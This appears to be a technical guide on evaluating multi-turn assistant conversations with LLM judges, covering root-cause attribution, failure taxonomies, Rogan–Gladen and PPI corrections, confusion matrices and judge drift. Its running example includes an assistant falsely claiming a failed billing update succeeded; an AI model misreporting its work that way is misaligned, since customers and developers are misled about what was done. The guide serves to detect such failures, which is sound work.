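The same entry describes a test that can show whether two faults are connected. The developer keeps the first part of a real conversation and has the assistant continue from there. In the running example, the developer would correct turn 4, adjust the customer's answer, make the billing function fail again, and generate turn 6 several times. If the assistant still claims success, the false claim doesn't depend on the forgetting, and the developer should count both faults.

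*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an earlier reply causing a later fault. A user asks for code that groups data with the method UMAP, and three exchanges later asks for t-SNE instead. The assistant copies a setting from its UMAP code into the new code, where it causes a bug. When the researchers removed the previous reply from the conversation, the model wrote correct code. The earlier reply contained no mistake that a reader could have marked as the first failure, because the setting was wrong only for t-SNE.

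People may also notice a failure well after its cause. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) has annotators mark the step that caused a failure and the step at which the agent first recognizes that something is wrong:

delay = step of first recognition − step of the cause

If an agent opens the wrong file at step 5 and realizes this at step 12, the delay is 7 steps. The running example has no delay to measure because the assistant never acknowledges the failed update. The annotators agreed well on whether a run had completed its task, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88 depending on the agent, but this is easier to judge than where the failure began.

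*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares people's and models' labels with the agent's chance of success at each point in a run. Most labels fell on steps where the chance of success had already dropped or did not change. This was true of one software engineer and of several models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The comparison with the engineer covered only 40 runs, ten of them decoys, but it suggests that readers tend to mark the place where a failure becomes visible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also distinguishes the final symptom from the decisive error behind it.

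A judge that sorts failures by type often labels the symptom rather than the cause. For example, it might label a wrong address on an invoice as a false statement, although the assistant lost the right address ten messages earlier. The judge's instructions should specify which to record, since a count of symptoms shows what customers experience and a count of causes shows what developers should change.

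### Where the list of types comes from

Every judge in these studies works from a list that someone wrote. The list can be fixed in advance, based on earlier research or the product's requirements. MultiChallenge, Scale's benchmark for conversations, tests four abilities, which Gupta and Siegel list in *MultiChallenge Update* as retaining instructions, inferring from what the user said earlier, staying consistent and editing successive versions of a text. A fixed list lets a team compare this month's results with last month's and write careful definitions before anyone labels a conversation.

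But a judge working from a fixed list can only find the failures on it. In the running example, the repeated question might count as a memory failure, while the false claim and the unfinished request have no obvious place among the four abilities. Benchmarks built from such a list can hide the problem. Tang and colleagues had a model write conversations with seven types of flaw and then tested judges on the same seven types. High scores on that test show that judges can learn to tell the types apart, but the types may still miss failures in real conversations. Tang and colleagues did ask Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for missing types in two existing benchmarks, and they reviewed its suggestions. Gupta and Siegel also revised about 54 of their tasks to make them less ambiguous, which a team can't do with its customers' messages.

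A second way is to have people read conversations and name the faults they find. Husain calls this error analysis and recommends doing it before using any automated metric. hamel.dev's *Multi-Turn Chat Evals* describes his advice to Windmill, whose assistant collects employees' feedback about their colleagues. Reviewers should pass or fail each conversation, write down why, and look for patterns in the explanations. In one example, the assistant asks about a colleague, the user has no feedback, and the assistant says that's fine. Husain fails the conversation for three reasons: the question came at a bad time, the assistant didn't ask why there was no feedback, and the exchange achieved nothing.

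People's notes are useful in this example because a metric for politeness or relevance would probably pass all the assistant's messages, and a general list of failure types is unlikely to include "asked at a bad time". The notes also need sorting, because the first two reasons are faults a developer can fix separately, while the third describes the result.

The failures reviewers find depend on which conversations they read. Windmill's team started with conversations in which users said they had no feedback. An online shop that started with complaints would learn a lot about rude or unhelpful replies, but the customer in the running example leaves satisfied and wouldn't complain until a bill went to the old address. Reviewers may also see the faults they expect, and once they have agreed on a list, their agreement partly reflects their discussions. Cemri and colleagues' test on new systems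 is a good check against this, because it applied the definitions to runs that hadn't been used to develop them.

Reading is slow, too. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 runs in Who&When, or 27 minutes per run. Deshpande and colleagues report 30 to 40 minutes per run. Support conversations are usually much shorter, so a few dozen may take an afternoon.

The third way is to have a judge write reason strings for many failed conversations, then group similar ones and name each group. *TraceSIR* (2026) describes a system in which models diagnose individual runs and combine the diagnoses into a report. This approach covers far more conversations than people could read and can reveal faults nobody thought to list. *TraceSIR* also warns that the analysis depends on the underlying models and that very large collections would need further steps to keep the reports clear.

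Anything the judge misses will also be missing from the grouped reasons. If the criterion is about unfinished requests, nearly every reason will mention one, so a large group with that name reflects the prompt more than the assistant's behavior. A reason also may not match why the judge gave the score, or may name a symptom instead of the cause. In the t-SNE example, a judge that saw only the final code would reasonably write "uses an unsuitable setting", and the conversation would be grouped with coding errors. The developer would need to read the earlier reply to see that the assistant had copied its own code.

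Groups can also form around the topic of a conversation instead of the fault. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) lists clusters of failures in tasks that models worked on together. The largest, with 109 cases, is moving without confirming the layout, mostly in a puzzle with a cube. Others include stating a status without confirmation and assuming that mappings are correct without checking, and each is most common in a different task. These could all be forms of one fault, acting on unconfirmed information. Similarly, if a shop's assistant misreports errors from every tool, grouping the judge's reasons might produce "billing update failed" and "delivery change failed" as separate types.

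The circularity is greatest when models write the reasons, group them and then label new conversations with the resulting list. The models may agree because they use the same criteria for failure. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* shows a way to avoid this. Claude Opus 4.7 read failed runs and described what went wrong, and the researchers used the descriptions to write definitions with examples. Two separate panels of three people then labeled 182 other failed runs.

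Agreement between the panels was 0.66, which the researchers treat as a ceiling for the judge. They counted a type as present if either panel had named it, which keeps faults that one panel missed along with any that one panel imagined. A team with fewer resources could have two people use the draft list to label 50 new conversations and write down every fault that doesn't fit. If several notes describe the same fault, such as confirming an update that failed, the list needs another type.

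## Counting failures with a judge that errs

Once a team has settled on a list of failure types, it can estimate how common each one is by having a judge label every conversation and counting the labels. This count can be far from the true number even when the judge is right about most conversations. If the team knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the count, but the correction needs more human labels than one might expect.

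Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound conversations that it passes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations contain an unfinished request, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished request | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No unfinished request | 95 | 855 | 950 |
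| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The judge classifies 895 of the 1,000 conversations correctly, but it reports a failure rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 5%. Only 40 of the 135 flagged conversations are real failures. The other 95 are false alarms, which outnumber the real failures caught because there are 19 times as many sound conversations as failed ones.

The error in the judge's reported failure rate depends on the base rate, which is the true share of conversations that fail. If half the conversations failed, the same judge would report only 45%. At a base rate of one third, the misses and false alarms would cancel out and the reported rate would be correct. Improvements also look smaller than they are. If the team halves the failures from 50 to 25, the reported rate falls only from 13.5% to about 11.8%.

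Many judges are much better at passing good work than at catching bad work. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports a test in which 14 models evaluated feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.96 would flag about 50 of the 1,000 conversations above, which nearly matches the true number of failures. But only 12 or 13 of the flagged conversations would be real failures, and if the true rate doubled to 10%, the reported rate would rise only to 6.1%.

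### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The flagged conversations consist of the failures the judge catches and the sound conversations it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

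For the judge in the table, the corrected failure rate is (0.135 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.7 = 0.05, which matches the true rate of 5%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to LLM judges. It counts a correct response as the positive case, so what it calls sensitivity is called specificity here, and vice versa. The Python library *judgy* also corrects a judge's success rate. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian views in language models, uses the same formula under the name "adjusted count".

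The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags conversations at random. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the inputs. An error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes the result by 1.4 points when J is 0.7, and by almost 5 points when J is 0.21, as it is for the lopsided judge above.

Errors in the specificity matter even more when failures are rare. If the team in the first example measured a specificity of 0.88 instead of 0.9, the formula would return 2.2% instead of 5%.

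### How certain the corrected rate is

To measure sensitivity and specificity, people label some conversations that the judge has also labeled. The corrected rate then has three sources of chance error, which Lee and colleagues combine in one formula:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/mₛ + t² × se(1 − se)/m_f] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate among n judged conversations, t is the corrected rate, and se and sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. People have labeled m_f failures and m_s sound conversations. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate.

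Suppose people label 200 random conversations and find 10 failures, and the judge labels another 1,000. The failure rate corrected for the judge's errors is 5%, with an interval from 0% to about 12%. If the team ignored the judge and counted the failures in the 200 conversations labeled by people, the interval would be about 2% to 8%.

So with the same number of human labels, correcting the judge's count can give a worse estimate than counting failures from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge can label unlimited conversations, both must reach about 0.96 for the correction to beat human counting at a true rate of 5%. At 0.9, the correction wins only for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of replies, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini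 was on an easier benchmark.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels differently. It measures how far the judge's flagged rate exceeds the human rate on the labeled conversations, and subtracts the difference from the flagged rate on the rest. In the example, this is 13.5% − 8.5% = 5%. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and lets the judge adjust it:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate on unlabeled conversations − flagged rate on labeled ones)

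The weight λ is small for a poor judge, so the result stays close to the human count. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI gives tighter intervals than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Their variance formulas give these approximate intervals for the example:

| Method | 95% interval around 5% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0–11.8% |
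| PPI | 0.2–9.8% |
| Human labels alone | 2.0–8.0% |
| PPI++ | 2.2–7.8% |

Even with the best method, the judge adds little. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all conversations))

ρ is the correlation between the human and judge labels. In the example ρ² is 0.2, so 200 labels are worth 240. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. If half the conversations failed, the same judge would have a ρ² of about 0.5. A judge that is useful for counting a common failure may therefore be nearly useless for counting a rare one.

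The correction is needed even when the judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, using a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 led to a false finding of a difference between two systems about 37% of the time, when the statistical test's false positive rate should have been 5%.

### Several failure types

When a judge sorts failures into types, it can also confuse one type with another. A confusion matrix records how often. Suppose 100 failed conversations contain one defect each: 60 unfinished requests, 30 cases of forgotten information and 10 false claims. The matrix shows the share of each true type that receives each label:

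| True type | Labeled unfinished | Labeled forgotten | Labeled false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished request | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Forgotten information | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| False claim | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Multiplying each row by the true number of conversations gives the judge's piles:

| True type | Labeled unfinished | Labeled forgotten | Labeled false claim | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
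| Unfinished request | 42 | 12 | 6 | 60 |
| Forgotten information | 3 | 24 | 3 | 30 |
| False claim | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Judge's total | 46 | 39 | 15 | 100 |

The judge's count of false claims is 50% too high, and only 6 of the 15 conversations it put in that category belong there. Its counts also show forgetting as almost as common as unfinished requests, when unfinished requests are actually twice as common.

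The team sees only the bottom row. If it also knows the matrix, it can work backward:

reported counts = true counts × matrix

true counts = reported counts × inverse of the matrix

For false claims, the inverse gives −0.2 × 46 − 0.2 × 39 + 1.8 × 15 = 10. The same calculation recovers the 60 unfinished requests and the 30 cases of forgetting.

The correction changes the totals but doesn't relabel any conversation. A conversation labeled as a false claim still has a 40% chance of being one, a 40% chance of being an unfinished request and a 20% chance of being a case of forgetting. The team can use the corrected totals to decide what to fix first, but someone still has to read the 15 conversations with that label to find the six in which the assistant made a false claim.

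The corrected totals are also more sensitive to chance. If the judge happened to label 18 conversations as false claims instead of 15, the corrected number would rise from 10 to 16. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items in six categories, with 200 human labels. The correction removed most of the error in some categories. In one with a true count of 250, it changed the count from 312 to 265. But in another with a true count of 300, it changed the count from 322 to 280, so the error was about as large as before.

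The matrix also needs a row for sound conversations that the judge wrongly flags. The first example had 95 of these, and each would have gone into one of the piles. The matrix assumes one defect per conversation. When conversations have several, like the running example, the team can ask the judge about each defect type separately and apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to each set of answers.

### An ordering agent and its missing categories

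A matrix with two identical rows has no inverse, because the labels then give no way to tell those types apart. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found something close to this in a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. They tested the agent with generated conversations for a Singapore coffee brand, in English and Mandarin, with five to nine user turns each.

An LLM judge passed or failed each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic check gave the verdict the company acted on. For comparison, people read the full transcripts and tool calls:

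| Batch | Problems people found | Caught by the automatic check | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 9 recurring patterns | 2 (22%) | 6–55% |
| 100 conversations | 23 defects | 0 (0%) | 0–14% |

Zhang and colleagues present these figures as the judge's recall, but the check didn't use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, while the check failed none. Counting the notes would give a failure rate of 57%, while counting the check's verdicts would give 0%. Nobody measured how many of the notes were right, so the judge's specificity is unknown.

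The notes also show that the judge misfiles failures when its list lacks the right types. A keyword search found 114 notes describing cart or order confirmation problems, and the judge scored 113 of these under brand voice. Only one note was about tone. In one test, the customer mentioned a dairy allergy and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway, and the judge filed that under brand voice too. Of the 30 recurring problems that people found across all batches, 15 had no matching category. No correction can recover separate counts for cart, confirmation and tone problems from a single brand voice total.

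The Rogan–Gladen correction didn't change any measured rate in this study. In the batch of 100, the check flagged nothing, so the formula's numerator is specificity − 1, which is zero or negative whatever the true rate. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the check had flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate might have been 29% to 56%, but they assumed the specificity and took the sensitivity from recurring patterns instead of individual turns. They estimate that a proper correction would require about 200 labeled turns. They also suggest adding the missing categories and connecting them to the check, but have not tested this.

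The human reviewers also missed failures. When two people independently labeled 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. If the team had measured the judge against only one reviewer's labels, some of its correct flags could have counted as false alarms.

### When old error rates stop applying

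The main advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that a team can measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them. Suppose that a month later, the failure rate in the first example has risen from 5% to 20%. The judge now flags 24%, and the old sensitivity and specificity still give the right answer, (0.24 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 20%. With the old labels, PPI would give 15.5% and PPI++ only about 7.5%, because both rely on the earlier failure rate. Lee and colleagues make this their main argument for Rogan–Gladen, but reusing the measurements works only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

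The judge's sensitivity and specificity can change when the provider updates the judge model. Suppose sensitivity stays at 0.8 but specificity rises from 0.9 to 0.94. At a true failure rate of 5%, the judge flags 9.7% of conversations, and correcting that with the old specificity gives a failure rate of −0.4%. A negative rate is impossible, so the team can tell that something is wrong. If specificity fell instead, the corrected rate would rise, and the team could mistake this for a real increase in failures.

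In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of human-labeled items and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The items never change, so a shift in their scores has to come from the judge. Li tested this with a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 items and frequent rescoring, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and less frequent rescoring, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score instead raised false alarms in 75% of the runs on the first dataset when nothing had changed.

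After a judge update, the team can recalculate the error rates by running the new judge on the same labeled conversations. This doesn't work when the assistant changes, because those conversations contain the old assistant's replies. Suppose a new version of the assistant also fails 5% of the time, but its longer replies lower the judge's specificity to 0.8. The judge flags 23% of conversations. If the team corrects that rate using the old error rates, it gets an estimate of 18.6% and wrongly concludes that failures have almost quadrupled.

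*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

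The mix of failures can also change while the judge and the true failure rate stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) includes this in what it calls judge drift. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the requests that the assistant ignores, but only 40% of those it falsely claims to have completed. If 80% of the failures are ignored requests, the judge's overall sensitivity is 0.8. If the developers then fix most of those, but false claims grow to 80% of the failures, sensitivity falls to 0.5. With 50 failures in 1,000 conversations both before and after, a correction that still uses the old sensitivity would show the rate dropping from 5% to 2.9%, although just as many customers have an unfinished request.

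Some errors do carry over from one subject to another. Tang and colleagues found that the weak judges in RankJudge overused the evasion label to about the same degree in machine learning, biomedical and financial conversations. But one model wrote nearly all of those conversations, so the result doesn't show that error rates carry over to a different assistant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the judge again whenever the subject, criteria, response format or model generation changes.

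### Which conversations people should label, and how many

A random sample is the safest choice, but when failures are rare, most of the sampled conversations will be sound. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system compared, with 15 as the absolute minimum. At a failure rate of 5%, a random sample of 30 conversations has about a one in five chance of containing no failures, in which case the team can't measure the judge's sensitivity.

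Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend 100 to 200 labeled examples for each type of failure. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* suggests more than 200 labels, including 50 to 100 failures. Those numbers are sensible for checking whether a judge works, but counting a rare failure precisely takes more labels. With the judge from the first example and 10,000 judged conversations, a Rogan–Gladen interval of 2% to 8% requires labels for about 900 randomly chosen conversations. People could get the same interval by labeling about 200 conversations and ignoring the judge. The 900 labels are worthwhile only if the team can reuse the judge's measured error rates many times.

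Rare types of failure are even harder to count. If 5% of conversations fail and a tenth of those failures are false claims, people would have to read about 6,000 random conversations to find 30 false claims for the confusion matrix.

Teams can find failures faster by reading more of the conversations the judge flagged, but they have to weight the results. Suppose people read 100 of the 135 flagged conversations and find 30 failures, then read 100 of the 865 that passed and find one. Taken at face value, the judge caught 30 of 31 failures, a sensitivity of 97%. But each passed conversation in the sample stands for many more:

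estimated failures = 0.30 × 135 + 0.01 × 865 = 40.5 + 8.65 ≈ 49

The weighted sensitivity is 40.5 / 49, or about 82%, close to the true 80%. But the estimate depends heavily on how many failures people find among the passed conversations. If they had found three instead of one, the total would have been 66 instead of 49.

A team that reads only flagged conversations, or only those where two judges disagree, never sees the failures that every judge misses. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed system that avoids this. Each week, people review about 300 explanations drawn from everything the judge accepted, sent for revision or rejected, with extra weight on newer items.

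As with a cutoff, the labels used for the correction have to be separate from those used to improve the judge. Otherwise the measured sensitivity and specificity will be too high, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo counts even informal changes made after looking at disagreements between the judge and the labels as improving the judge. A developer who has already made such changes needs a fresh random sample.
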